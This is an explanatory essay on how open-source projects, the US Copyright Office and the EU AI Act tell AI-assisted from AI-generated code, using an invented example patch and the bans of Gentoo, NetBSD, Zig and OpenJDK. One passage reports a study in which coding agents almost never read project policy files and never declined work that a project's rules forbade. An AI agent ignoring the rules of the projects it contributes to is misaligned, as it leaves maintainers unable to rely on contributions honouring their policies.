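# AI-Use Policies in Software: Telling Assisted Work from Generated Work

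## How code is written with AI, and what a rule can look at

An AI-use policy is a written rule about when people may use artificial intelligence to make work they submit, publish or sell. Many are written by open-source software projects, whose public licences let anyone read, change and redistribute their code. Copyright offices, regulators and game stores write them too. The usual aim is to distinguish work that a person did with some AI help from work that AI did in a person's name.

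Work is AI-assisted if a person made it and used an AI tool at some stage, however much the tool contributed. Text or code is AI-generated if its wording came from an AI model, even if a person edited it later. By these definitions, a single change to a program can be both, so a project that welcomes assisted work but refuses generated work has to decide how to handle such changes. Some policies define the terms differently, and others use them without defining them.

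### Patches, maintainers and sign-offs

A program's source code is a collection of text files. Outsiders propose changes to it by sending patches, which list the lines to remove and the lines to add. On GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, contributors submit patches as "pull requests". Other projects take patches by email, including the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Maintainers have the authority to accept or refuse patches in a project. Large projects have many maintainers, each responsible for one part, while small projects often have only one or two volunteers.

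*Submitting patches*, in the Linux kernel documentation, says that each patch should solve one problem. The contributor should describe the problem, its effect on users and the change itself in plain English, so that a reviewer can check whether the code does what its author meant it to do. The contributor also has to answer reviewers' comments. Once a maintainer accepts the patch, Git, the program that most projects use to keep their history, stores it as a "commit", and the description becomes the commit message. Someone who wonders years later why a line is there can read that message.

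Commit messages often end in trailers (or tags), which are labelled lines in a fixed format. Kernel developers use "Reported-by:" to credit whoever found a bug and "Reviewed-by:" to name someone who reviewed the change. The trailer with the most legal weight is "Signed-off-by:", followed by a name and an email address. By adding it, a contributor affirms the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO).

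The Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)* is a short statement in which the signer certifies one of three things, without having to specify which. She created the contribution "in whole or in part" and has the right to submit it under the project's licence; or it builds on earlier work that, to the best of her knowledge, carries a suitable open-source licence; or someone else who made the same certification gave it to her and she has not modified it. She also accepts that the record, including her name, stays public indefinitely. The DCO is a one-way statement, not a contract or a licence. Kernel maintainers adopted it after SCO Group, a software company, claimed in litigation in the early 2000s that its code had gone into the kernel without permission. They wanted a documented chain of who had submitted what.

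Those clauses don't mention understanding, so a person may sign off on code she cannot explain, provided she has the right to submit it. For a long time this hardly mattered, because someone who had typed out a patch generally knew what it did. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) lists among the assumptions of open source that a patch has a human author who understands it. AI tools let people produce code without understanding it, and they also make the DCO's wording harder to apply. A coding agent is not a person and does not certify anything, so the clause about receiving a patch from someone else cannot cover its output. "In whole or in part" may well cover code that a contributor and a model wrote together. Whether the contributor has "the right to submit it" depends on whether the model reproduced somebody's existing code and, more awkwardly, on how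 copyright law treats AI output.

### From a question to an agent

In the lightest use of AI, a programmer asks a model what an error message means, reads the answer and writes the code herself, so the patch may contain none of the model's wording. With autocompletion, the model proposes the rest of a line or a whole function in the editor as she types, and she accepts it with a keystroke or keeps typing. In a chat, she describes what she wants, gets back a block of code, and copies it into her files, usually with changes.

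Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, group these uses under a first generation of tools, which only propose text that the developer has to read, place and run. They date that generation from 2019 and treat the preview of GitHub Copilot in June 2021 and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as its main later steps. Second-generation tools operate the computer. They open and edit files, run commands and tests, read the errors and try again, while the developer specifies the task and verifies the result. No widely used tool did this before March 2024, and mass-market versions arrived between November 2024 and May 2025. Quispe and Xu define the generations by who or what executes the steps, not by the quality of the model.

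A coding agent is a second-generation system. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a language model running in a loop with access to tools. The programmer gives the agent a task, say to fix a bug and make the tests pass, and a surrounding program, the harness, sends the task to the model. The model replies with requests to use tools, such as searching the project, editing a file or running the tests. The harness carries them out, first asking the user's permission if she has set it up that way, and then sends the model the whole exchange with the results added. The loop ends when the model's reply marks the task as complete. Some users approve every step, while others let the agent run unattended until it opens a pull request, and the resulting patch can look the same either way.

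Unlike autocompletion, agents tend to leave tracks in a project. Many add a "Co-authored-by:" trailer with the agent's name to each commit, and developers often keep files of standing instructions for agents alongside the code. Users can switch the trailers off, as Robbes and colleagues note, so any count based on these tracks misses some use. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) looked at 12,794 projects started since the end of August 2025. In early April 2026 they estimated that 72 to 76 percent of these had adopted coding agents, compared with 26 to 33 percent of older projects. The sample leaves out projects with fewer than 100 commits, 5,000 lines of code or 10 "stars" (GitHub users' marks of interest), and a great many of the new projects were themselves tools for AI agents, so the figure does not describe software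 at large. It also does not measure how much code the agents wrote, because a project counts as an adopter even if someone used an agent only occasionally.

### The example patch

Almost any rule on AI use is easy to apply to a patch that a person typed unaided, or to one that an agent wrote and nobody read. The example patch below, which is invented, falls in between.

A contributor to an open-source project fixes a bug with a patch of 40 lines of program code and 120 lines of tests, which are small programs that run the code and check its results. A coding agent wrote the first version of both. She rewrote 25 of the 40 lines of program code by hand, with autocompletion switched on, and left the tests unchanged. She understands all the code and tests. A model drafted the patch description from her notes.

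A maintainer who wants to know what part AI played in this could ask at least three questions.

| Question | Program code (40 lines) | Tests (120 lines) | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many lines have AI wording in them? | 15 to 40 | 120 | Probably all |
| Who wrote the first version? | The agent | The agent | She wrote the notes, a model the draft |
| Who understands it? | She does | She does | She does |

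The line count is the hardest measure to pin down. The agent's wording survives unchanged in 15 of the 40 lines of program code, or 37.5 percent. With the tests included, it survives in 135 of 160 lines, about 84 percent. So whether the patch is mostly hers or mostly the agent's depends on whether tests count. Autocompletion may also have supplied parts of the 25 lines she rewrote, and nobody kept track. If one completed word is enough to make a line AI-generated, the total could reach 160.

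Asking who wrote first gives a clearer answer, because later rewriting doesn't change who did. The answer can still be disputed. If she deleted the agent's 25 lines and solved the problem again from scratch, someone could argue that the replacements are new code with a human origin. That argument is harder to make if she went through the lines one at a time, changing names and conditions, even though the finished lines might be identical in both cases.

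The contributor understands the patch as well as if she had typed all of it herself. Her understanding is the only thing a maintainer can check without knowing the patch's history, by asking her why a particular condition is there and what would break without it. For everything else, the maintainer has to take her word, because a patch contains only the finished lines and no record of how they were written unless she adds a trailer.

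### Bright-line rules and standards

A project that has settled on a question still has to choose how to phrase the rule. Legal theorists distinguish bright-line rules, which people can apply without judgement ("no more than 20 AI-generated lines in a patch"), from standards, which require judgement ("disclose substantial AI use"). In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991) gives the example of a police officer. If she is told to ticket all drivers above 55 miles per hour and nobody else, she only has to establish the car's speed, but if she is told to "ensure safe driving", she has to work out what safe driving is. Schauer treats rules and standards as regions of a continuum, and AI policies fall all along it.

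*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis of law, distinguishes rules from standards by when they get their content. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while whoever judges the case decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules therefore typically cost more to create, and standards cost more to use, both for people working out what they may do and for the adjudicator who later reviews the case. People are more likely to comply when they can find out at little cost how a rule or standard applies to what they are about to do.

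Kaplow's reasoning about legal commands also applies to software projects. Maintainers who want a limit of 20 lines have to argue about the number once, while those who ask for disclosure of "substantial" use skip that argument but then have a smaller version of it over one patch after another. Contributors also have to guess what the maintainers will consider substantial. A project that receives five outside patches a year may find this tolerable, but the case for a number is much stronger at five a day.

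Kaplow also separates the choice between a rule and a standard from how detailed a command should be. A bright-line rule can be intricate, such as a 20-line threshold that excludes tests, blank lines and files generated by a build tool, and a standard can be one sentence long. Detail brings a rule closer to its purpose but makes it harder to learn.

A bright-line rule gives up some fit with its purpose. Schauer describes a rule as a generalization that stands in for some reason behind it. A minimum driving age of sixteen, for example, is meant to ensure that drivers are responsible. The rule is over-inclusive because it excludes fifteen-year-olds who would drive responsibly, and under-inclusive because it allows adults who drive recklessly. In Schauer's account, a rule exists only so far as people follow it even in such cases. If people set it aside whenever it doesn't serve its purpose,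 it is only a rule of thumb.

Whether a rule fits depends on the reason for it. Suppose maintainers cap AI-generated code at 20 lines because they are tired of reviewing code that nobody understands. The cap is too strict for the example patch, which exceeds it once the tests are counted, though its author can explain every line. It is too lenient for ten lines that someone pasted from a chat and cannot explain. If the maintainers are worried about copyright instead, the author's understanding doesn't matter, and rejecting the patch may be exactly what they intended. When a project doesn't state its reason, people have to guess whether a given refusal is a mistake.

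Schauer's fullest argument for accepting the misfit between a rule and its purpose is in *Playing by the Rules* (Schauer, 1991). According to DeCew's (1994) review, he finds the familiar appeals to fairness and predictability insufficient on their own and relies more on arguments about error and power. People who weigh everything afresh make mistakes through bias, ignorance or confusion, and a rule protects against those, though it produces some wrong results of its own. A rule also takes authority away from the person applying it, which matters in a project with dozens of maintainers. Under a fixed numerical threshold, a reviewer who hates AI has no more room to refuse a patch than one who uses it all day.

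Schauer's third consideration is stability, meaning that rules hold past judgements in place. This helps where the world changes slowly, but a limit written for autocompletion may make little sense two years later, when contributors are handing whole tasks to agents. A standard ages better, because each maintainer interprets "substantial" according to the tools in use at the time.

### Heaps of code

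Anyone who tries to write down where assisted work stops and generated work starts runs into the sorites paradox. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and if adding a single grain never turns something into a heap, a million grains do not make one either. The argument relies on what philosophers call tolerance, the idea that a tiny difference cannot change whether a vague word applies. The same reasoning works for code. A patch typed by hand is not AI-generated, and accepting one completed word does not make it so, nor does accepting a second, and so on until the model has supplied every word of a patch that still counts as "not AI-generated". The argument runs equally well backwards, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) explains. By that reasoning, an agent's patch stays AI-generated even after a person has replaced all of it, word by word. Most theorists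 of vagueness think the reasoning is defective, but they disagree about why. Some hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can find, so one of the steps is false. Others hold that there is no fact of the matter about the cases in the middle.

On either view, the extreme cases are still clear. A million grains make a heap and one does not. Edmund Burke wrote in 1770, in a passage that Claremont McKenna College has online, that no one can draw a line between day and night, yet light and darkness are "upon the whole tolerably distinguishable". Similarly, a maintainer who cannot say where assistance becomes generation can still tell a patch typed unaided from one that an agent wrote and nobody read, given an honest account of how each was made, so the lack of a clear border is a poor argument for having no policy.

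Vague rules are likely to lead to some arbitrary decisions. Asgeirsson's *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy* discusses an example from the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott, in which the law requires prosecution "within a reasonable time". Suppose a row of defendants are identical except that each has waited one day longer than the last. No single day seems to matter, yet somewhere in the row the courts must try one defendant and dismiss the charges against the next. In Endicott's view, replacing the phrase with a number of days does not solve the problem, because a precise limit can also be arbitrary, by departing from the reasons for having the law. Software projects face the same choice. With a limit of 20 lines, the arbitrary step is between 20 and 21, and contributors know that in advance. With a word like "substantial", the step is wherever the maintainer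 handling the case puts it, though a careful maintainer will at least choose a point that the project's reasons support.

### Five kinds of rule

The policies that projects and public bodies have written so far mostly use one or more of five kinds of rule:

- Bans, under which a project refuses AI-generated code, or sometimes any contribution that AI had a part in. The drafters still have to settle whether autocompletion counts.
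- Size limits, under which a small amount of AI-generated code is acceptable and more is not. Everything then turns on what people count, and the example patch shows how far the totals can diverge.
- Origin tests, under which the deciding fact is who or what first wrote the text, however much anyone edited it afterwards.
- Disclosure rules, which require or encourage contributors to say that they used AI, often in a trailer such as "Assisted-by:". A disclosure rule alone keeps nothing out. It gives maintainers information and leaves the decision with them.
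- Understanding tests, under which contributors must be able to explain and defend the change, whoever wrote it.

Bans and size limits come closest to bright-line rules, while an understanding test is entirely a standard. Many policies combine several kinds of requirement. For example, a policy may refuse patches that an agent submits on its own, ask for disclosure of any other AI use, and require the human contributor to pass an understanding test.

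## Gentoo, NetBSD and Zig: banning AI-assisted code

Projects that ban AI-assisted code still have to decide what counts as AI use, and their definitions differ widely. On 11 November 2026, Open Source Says No, a catalogue of AI policies, listed 22 projects with bans. One of them, the PDF tool pdfcpu, refuses only work "created substantially by AI tools". Another, the C library collection stb, refuses even code that a person wrote and an AI model then reviewed.

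### The texts and their reasons

Gentoo is a Linux distribution, an operating system that volunteers assemble from the Linux kernel and thousands of outside programs. On 14 April 2024 its council voted unanimously for a ban, as Górny announced in *AI policy approved* (2024). Gentoo's *AI policy* (2024) forbids contributing any content "created with the assistance of Natural Language Processing artificial intelligence tools". The policy's first concern is copyright. AI output might infringe someone else's rights, and it might also weaken Gentoo's own copyright, on which its copyleft licences depend. These licences require anyone who passes the software on to do so under the same terms. On quality, the policy acknowledges that a careful person can get good help from a language model, but Gentoo can't rely on everyone being careful. It also objects to the AI business itself, citing training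 on copyrighted work, energy and water use, harm to employees, and spam. The council may revisit the ban if someone makes the case for a tool without these problems, but it does not appear to have done so.

NetBSD, a free operating system descended from Berkeley's version of Unix, adopted its rule about a month later. In *Adds the current policy on LLM generated code to the website* (2024), a message of 15 May, a developer reported adding it to the commit guidelines, under an existing ban on "tainted" code. Under that ban, developers who commit other people's code must check that the licence permits it and ask the authors whether they copied from anyone. The new rule covers code generated by a large language model (LLM) "or similar technology", such as GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT or Code Llama. Such code "is presumed to be tainted", and nobody may commit it without prior written approval from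 core, the group that leads the project. The guidelines give no separate reason for the rule, but its placement suggests that the concern is copyright. Other items on the same list already require developers to commit only code that they know and have tested.

Zig is a programming language that Andrew Kelley created and a small non-profit foundation maintains. In April 2026, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) described its AI ban as one of the most stringent in any major open-source project. The wording he quoted covered bug reports, pull requests and comments. The list in Zig's *Code of Conduct* is now longer and begins with "No LLM-generated content, whether it be code or prose". People may not paraphrase such content, use an LLM to translate, fix spelling or find bugs, or brainstorm with one and share the results. They also may not talk in the project's spaces about using chatbots.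 In an interview transcribed as *Zig 2026* (2026), Kelley explained the policy by saying that AI contributions are "invariably garbage". The ban was still in force in October 2026.

OpenJDK, the open-source project behind the Java platform, has the easiest of the four bans to interpret because its policy includes a question-and-answer section. Its governing board approved the interim policy in early April 2026, and Oracle, the project's corporate sponsor, is working on a permanent one. The interim policy bars content "generated, in part or in full, by large language models" or similar systems, including in emails and wiki pages. The board cites the burden on reviewers, the safety of the critical systems that run on Java, and intellectual property. Oracle requires contributors to own the rights to what they submit, and courts are still deciding whether people own the rights to what a model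 writes for them. *Debian AI Vote has Divided the Community* (Prakash, 2026) still described the ban as current at the end of August.

### Where each ban draws its line

In the table, "by its wording" marks a use that the drafters did not name but that an ordinary reading of the rule covers.

| Use of AI | Gentoo | NetBSD | Zig | OpenJDK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code from outside projects | Permits packages of AI-assisted software | No exemption | No rule | No rule |
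| Autocompletion by an LLM | Bans, by its wording | Bans without core's approval | Bans, by its wording | Bans |
| Translation | Bans, by its wording | No rule | Bans | Bans, by its wording |
| Spelling help | Bans, by its wording | No rule | Bans | Bans LLM tools, permits others |
| Searching and asking questions | Unclear | No rule | Bans sharing the results | Permits |
| Finding bugs | Unclear | No rule | Bans | Permits |
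| Code that a person rewrote after seeing AI output | Bans, by its wording | Unclear | Bans paraphrase | Bans if any AI wording remains |

Much of the difference is in the wording. NetBSD's rule applies to code that a model *generated*, so it doesn't cover a bug report in machine-translated English. Gentoo's applies to content created with a model's *assistance*, which could include almost anything. When Michał Górny, posting as mgorny, announced the ban in a social media post, someone asked whether it would affect Firefox Translations, which uses machine learning but is not an LLM. The policy has no list of tools that would settle the question. Someone on a Gentoo mailing list suggested that the phrasing was not ideal and that the project should define acceptable uses.

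OpenJDK's board lets contributors ask a model to explain, debug or review code, or to comment on a draft document, provided that they write all the text they contribute themselves. Spell-checkers and autocompletion are allowed unless they rely on large language models or similar deep-learning systems. This rule is fairly clear in principle, though contributors may not know which kind of autocompletion their editor uses.

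Zig's rule on brainstorming goes further than any of the others because it applies "even if you create the prose". Someone who asks a chatbot how to reply to a comment and then writes the reply herself has broken the rule, and the only evidence is her own memory and the chatbot's logs.

A ban on AI-assisted code is hard to apply to imported code, which makes up most of what an operating system ships. Gentoo exempts software whose own developers used AI. Without that exemption, it could not ship the Linux kernel, which accepts AI-assisted patches. OSNews called such a division reasonable but "deeply unsatisfying". It also described a case at OpenBSD, a system related to NetBSD that is strict about licences but had no stated rule on AI. OpenBSD had merged a new version of tmux, a program for managing terminal windows, into its base system, and users then found that the update contained LLM-written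 code. According to a reader quoted by OSNews, the lead developers had still not said whether they considered this acceptable nearly six weeks after the question first came up. NetBSD's guidelines have no exemption for imports, so, read strictly, a developer who brings in an outside program should ask its developers about AI and take any AI-generated parts to core.

### The example patch

All four projects would refuse the example patch as it stands, but what its author could do about that differs.

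She could do very little to make the patch acceptable to Gentoo. The agent wrote the first version and a model drafted the description, so AI assisted in creating the patch even if she rewrites it. But if the bug is in a program that Gentoo only packages, she can send the same patch to that program's developers. If they accept it, Gentoo's users will get it with the next version.

Under NetBSD's guidelines, the 15 unchanged lines and the 120 lines of tests are presumed tainted. The 25 lines she rewrote are harder to classify, particularly if her autocompletion tool was Copilot, which the guidelines name. The description isn't code, so the clause doesn't apply to it. Core could approve the whole patch in writing, but the guidelines give no criteria for approval, and no such approval or refusal appears to be public.

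OpenJDK's policy covers nearly the same case, in which someone generates 100 lines with an AI agent, edits ten of them and asks whether she may contribute the result. She may not, because some of the code is still AI-generated. She could contribute it if she replaced the remaining lines, the tests and the description with her own work, without LLM-based completion. No generated content would then remain, and the policy allows her to learn from the agent in private. The same problem remains as before, because the policy does not settle whether changing names and conditions line by line would count as her own work.

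Under Zig's rule every part fails, and a rewritten version would probably fail too, because it would count as a paraphrase. The ban on talking about LLM use also makes it hard for her to explain herself. Her understanding of the code doesn't help her under any of these rules, which is odd in Zig's case, because understanding is a major part of the argument for its ban.

### The case for a ban

Loris Cro, who looks after the Zig community for the foundation, argues for the ban in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (Cro, 2026). Reviewing a newcomer's first patch often takes longer than writing the change oneself. Zig's maintainers do it anyway, betting that the person will stay, learn the code and become someone they can trust with larger work. Cro compares this to poker, where "you play the person, not the cards". The team receives more pull requests than it can review, so time spent on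 one person's work is unavailable for someone else's. Cro doesn't think all AI use is bad, and he accepts that a valid contributor could use an LLM. But he claims that most LLM users who came to Zig were poor bets, and that betting on them is irrational while there is a large pool of contributors without that risk.

Willison made a stronger version of the argument: even a perfect patch is no use if a model wrote it, because reviewing it does nothing to produce a new trusted contributor. If a model wrote most of a patch, a maintainer could ask her own model for the same thing. This argument is strong when a contributor passes a reviewer's questions to a chatbot and pastes back the answers, but much weaker for the author of the example patch, who would learn from a review as much as anyone. In Schauer's terms, the ban is over-inclusive in that case. Zig accepts the loss because sorting good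 LLM users from bad ones would also take reviewing time.

The copyright argument depends on the licence. When members of NYC*BUG (2026), a New York BSD user group, discussed NetBSD's rule in April 2026, FreeBSD developer Warner Losh wrote that unedited AI-generated code probably has no copyright protection. He added that it almost certainly doesn't copy anyone's code, at least in the fields he works in, where models have seen thousands of examples. Fields with fewer examples "may not be so lucky". Since BSD licences let people reuse code with hardly any conditions, a BSD project loses little if part of its code turns out to be in the public domain. Losh would accept AI-generated code from developers who can explain every line.

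Losh's estimate is one programmer's reading of the law, but if it is right, it weakens the case for NetBSD's ban much more than the case for Gentoo's. A copyleft licence can only bind people who need permission to copy, so it doesn't cover code that nobody owns. Oracle's case is different because its contributor agreement requires ownership. Yet GraalVM, another Oracle-backed Java project, uses the same agreement and permits AI assistance, as InfoQ reports in *Oracle's OpenJDK Bans Generative AI Contributions While Oracle's GraalVM Allows Them* (2026). GraalVM makes the human contributor responsible for the whole change.

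Of Gentoo's objections, the ethical one best justifies a ban. If the harm lies in how companies train and run the models, neither careful review nor disclosure reduces it, so a project that doesn't want to support the industry has a reason to refuse even excellent AI-assisted work. The exemption for upstream software is in tension with this reasoning, although a distribution has little practical choice about that.

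### Enforcement and good faith

The usual objection to these bans is that nobody can check compliance. OpenJDK's board concedes that reliably telling human from AI content is, in general, "impossible". Reviewers who see evidence of AI use must tell the contributor, and then the project lead if the contributor doesn't remove the content. The policy's list of clues includes emoji, needlessly defensive code and anything "uncannily cheerful or meticulous". The project also requires every contributor to tick a box confirming that the patch complies. When this requirement was introduced, a maintainer who signs as Kevin told people with open pull requests that the system would block the requests until they added the box. The box can't detect AI content, but, like a sign-off under the DCO, it makes contributors state explicitly that they complied, so they can be caught if they lie.

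Zig's maintainers have caught contributors using LLMs when they could not discuss their own code. Cro describes patches that looked fine, some from people who expressly denied using an LLM, until follow-up questions showed that the contributors were feeding reviewers' comments to one and repeating its mistakes. In practice, then, the maintainers partly enforce the ban by testing whether contributors understand their code, and someone who used an agent, understood the result and did not disclose it would probably pass.

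One complaint is that bans penalise honesty. The clearest sign of AI use on OpenJDK's list is a "Co-authored-by:" trailer naming an AI tool. Contributors who leave it on have their code refused, but they might get it merged if they switched the trailer off. Some people will break a ban without knowing that it exists, and their tools probably won't warn them. Open Source For You reports on a Peking University study in which coding agents, working unaided on 106 tasks from 49 projects, opened the relevant policy files in only 3.5 percent of runs. None of the four combinations of agent and model tested ever refused the work when a project's rules required it.

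Defenders of bans reply that this objection misunderstands the purpose of a ban. According to Cro, people who object that nobody can identify LLM work "have completely missed the point". Kelley, whom Willison quotes, admits that Zig has not caught every LLM-assisted patch, and compares the rule to a host telling guests not to smoke in his house. Petridis (2026), in *The GNOME LLM Policy That I Want*, a post about the GNOME desktop project, likewise thinks that such statements exist to shape social norms. Projects already rely on good faith for the DCO, since a maintainer can't see whether a contributor copied her code from her employer. Such a norm will keep out people who care what the project wants but does little about those who don't, and they probably send most of the worst patches. A published rule at least lets a maintainer close such patches without an argument.

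### Useful work turned away

Good faith doesn't answer the objection that bans make projects lose good code, and the loss grows as more contributors comply. The best-known example is Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, which the AI company Anthropic bought in December 2025. In April 2026, when Bun was still written in Zig, its developers kept their own copy of the Zig compiler and had recently made Bun compile four times faster with it. They said that, because of the ban, they did not plan to offer the change to Zig. The example is weakened by a Zig core contributor's explanation that the team would have rejected the patch anyway because it had consequences for the language's design.

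blue (2026), in *The Zig project is going nowhere*, a hostile essay, objects that the policy barely distinguishes a thousand unread lines from an assistant that helps someone to understand the compiler and fix a bug. That is true of the text, and the ban on finding bugs is the hardest part to defend on Cro's grounds, since a correct bug report is useful whoever sent it. The cost in patches is smaller for now. A project with more pull requests than reviewers can turn some away and still fill its reviewers' time. Prakash expects this to change as younger programmers grow up with AI tools and fewer people can, or want to, write code without them. If he is right, Cro's large pool of other contributors will shrink, and his bet will look worse.

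Some projects have already given up on bans or decided against them. Debian's developers, who maintain another Linux distribution, voted one down in August 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*). LibreOffice, the office suite, tightened its rules in November but did not ban all AI-assisted work. According to *Updated (and more restrictive) policy for LLM usage in LibreOffice development* (Saunders, 2026), the suite's compilers and outside components already contain AI-assisted code, and ignoring the growing number of security reports that involve LLMs would not help users.

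Libreboot, which makes free firmware for starting up computers, had a total ban on AI-generated code. Its founder dropped the ban in November 2026 as unrealistic, because Libreboot incorporates coreboot, a larger firmware project that accepts AI-generated contributions. Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026) describes the new policy, under which the project reverts or rewrites AI-generated code where it can. It has already removed one ThinkPad feature after an AI-generated fix for wireless problems that the feature had caused, so users who relied on it to limit battery charging must now set the limits by hand. The founder still plans to adopt some coreboot code that he suspects AI tools helped to write, if it is good enough, because it would replace proprietary Intel firmware.

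## The US Copyright Office and the EU AI Act: two legal tests

Gentoo and OpenJDK both give copyright as a reason for their bans, and NetBSD seems to have had the same worry. The US Copyright Office has been working out since 2023 which parts of a work made with AI belong to a person. The European Union's 2024 AI Act contains a different test, for when a company must mark its AI system's output as artificial. Neither test was designed for patches, and they give different results for the example patch.

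### Why copyright needs a human author

In the United States, copyright arises as soon as an author writes an original work down. Registration is optional, but owners of American works must register before they can sue, and applicants must state what the author created. The Copyright Act does not define "author", but the Office and the courts take it to mean a human being.

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, challenged that reading. In 2019 he applied to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture his AI system had made, and named the system as the sole author and himself only as the owner (Sterne Kessler, *Cert Denied, But One Thing Is Cert-ain*). The Office refused, and in 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy 2026, *Supreme Court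 denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). That leaves the ruling in place but does not make it a Supreme Court precedent.

Thaler's application named no human author, so the judges did not have to decide how much a person must contribute. Their ruling covers a patch that an agent wrote unattended, but not one that a programmer directed, cut and rewrote.

### How the Office divides a mixed work

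Under the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023), which took effect on 16 March of that year, examiners ask whether a person or the machine conceived and carried out the expressive parts of a work, such as its wording, imagery, and arrangement. Applicants may claim their own contributions, but they must disclose any AI-generated material that is "more than de minimis" and exclude it from the claim. Officials have since explained that material meets this threshold if it would be copyrightable had a person written it. Crowell & Moring's *New Copyright Office Guidelines for Works Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out that owners must also correct earlier registrations that did not disclose such material.

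The Office had just applied this method to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book by Kristina Kashtanova. She wrote the story herself and made the pictures with Midjourney, an image generator, but Weintraub's *Copyright Office Issues Guidance for Works Containing Material Generated by AI* (2023) notes that her application did not mention Midjourney. When the Office found out, it replaced the registration with one that covered her text and her selection and arrangement of words and pictures, but not the pictures themselves. She had retouched some of the pictures by hand. The Office found her changes to one character's lips too slight to protect, but accepted that more substantial edits could be protected.

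A novel by Elisa Shupe is a closer comparison to code. She produced the text with ChatGPT and, after an initial refusal, obtained a copyright registration in 2024 for the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of AI-generated text. Copying the whole book infringes her copyright, but anyone may reuse a single sentence.

In January 2025 the U.S. Copyright Office set out its reasoning in a longer report on what people can protect when they use AI. *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) gives the test as whether a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements". IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025) reports the Office's conclusion that, with current technology, "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control" to make the user an author.

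To illustrate this, officials asked an image generator for a cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The prompt was long, but it left the cat's breed and pose to the system, along with any clothes beneath the robe. The picture also included an unrequested human hand. Revising a prompt many times doesn't establish authorship either. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report* explains that the Office saw claims based on repeated revision as arguments from effort, which the Supreme Court had rejected as a basis for copyright in a 1991 case about a telephone directory. In the Office's view, repeated prompting is like re-rolling dice, and choosing the best result does not make someone its author.

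A person can still become the author of part of a work in two main ways. She can contribute her own expression, for example by giving the system a drawing, and she keeps her rights in whatever remains visible in the output. Or she can creatively select, arrange or modify the output. Some image generators let users pick regions of a picture and regenerate them one by one, and Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) notes that the Office expects some works made this way to qualify. At about the same time, the Office registered one such picture, *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, whose maker had reworked about 35 regions. Using AI only as an aid, for instance to brainstorm, does not weaken the author's claim to copyright. Sidley's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability* makes this point first.

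A federal court in Colorado is now reviewing the Office's view of prompting. Jason Allen entered at least 624 prompts into Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair, and then edited the result by hand. The Office was willing to consider his edits if he disclaimed the Midjourney image. He would not, so it refused registration, and he sued. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* reports that he compares his use of AI to using a camera. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in January, government lawyers asked the judge to uphold the refusal. The case still appears to be undecided. If Allen wins, programmers who steer an agent through dozens of corrections will have a much better copyright claim to the code it writes.

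### Thin protection for code

Copyright law treats programs as literary works but protects only their expression, not ideas, procedures or methods of operation. Most code is functional, and there are often only a few sensible ways to write it. When an idea can't be separated from its expression, courts don't protect the expression either.

In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), a federal appeals court in New York set out a procedure that many US courts have followed since. The judge first breaks the program down into levels, from its overall purpose to its individual instructions. She then removes whatever the law does not protect: elements dictated by efficiency or required for compatibility with other software, and anything already in the public domain. She compares only what remains with the allegedly infringing program. In a small bug fix, almost nothing may remain. Lawyers call protection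 "thin" when so little is left that only a near-identical copy would infringe.

The second step would presumably exclude AI-generated lines along with other public-domain material, but it may also exclude many hand-typed lines. Refusing AI code therefore protects a project's copyright less in a ten-line fix than in a new module, where the programmer has real choices about structure and naming.

### What the contributor can claim

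The Office hasn't published a decision on anything like the example patch, so this paragraph applies its method. The contributor told an agent to fix a bug, and the agent decided how the code would read. She is therefore not the author of the first version, however good her instructions were. Her copyright claim starts with the 25 lines she rewrote.

| Part of the patch | What she can claim | What she would disclaim |
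|---|---|---|
| 25 rewritten lines of program code | Her own wording, thinly protected | Any substantial stretch that autocompletion supplied |
| 15 unchanged lines of program code | Nothing in the lines themselves | All of them, unless they are trivial |
| 120 lines of tests | Nothing in the lines themselves | All of them |
| Description | Phrases from her notes that survive | The rest, if she registers it at all |

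So she can claim at most 25 of the 160 lines. If she only changed names and conditions in them, even those edits look more like Kashtanova's retouching of a character's lips, which the Copyright Office found too minor to protect.

The 15 unchanged lines are harder to classify than the tests. If the bug had only one natural fix, the lines wouldn't be copyrightable even if a person had written them, so the applicant doesn't need to disclaim them. The GNU Project treats about 15 lines as the threshold for a legally significant contribution, but the Copyright Office has no such number. The tests involve more free choices, such as which cases to check and what to call them, so the applicant is more likely to have to exclude them.

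She might also claim copyright in the selection and arrangement of the whole, as Shupe did. That claim is weak here because the program largely determines where the pieces go. It is much stronger for someone who has organised hundreds of AI-written functions into a program of her own design.

Few open-source projects register each patch, so these distinctions would mostly matter in a lawsuit over a whole program. The applicant for registration would then have to identify the AI-generated parts, perhaps years after their contributors had become unreachable. Good labels would help the applicant do this accurately, but a defendant could also use them to argue that the labelled parts are free for anyone to use. Projects with copyleft licences have the most to lose from that argument, although anyone who copies the whole program also copies the human-written parts.

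### Owning the output and copying someone else's code

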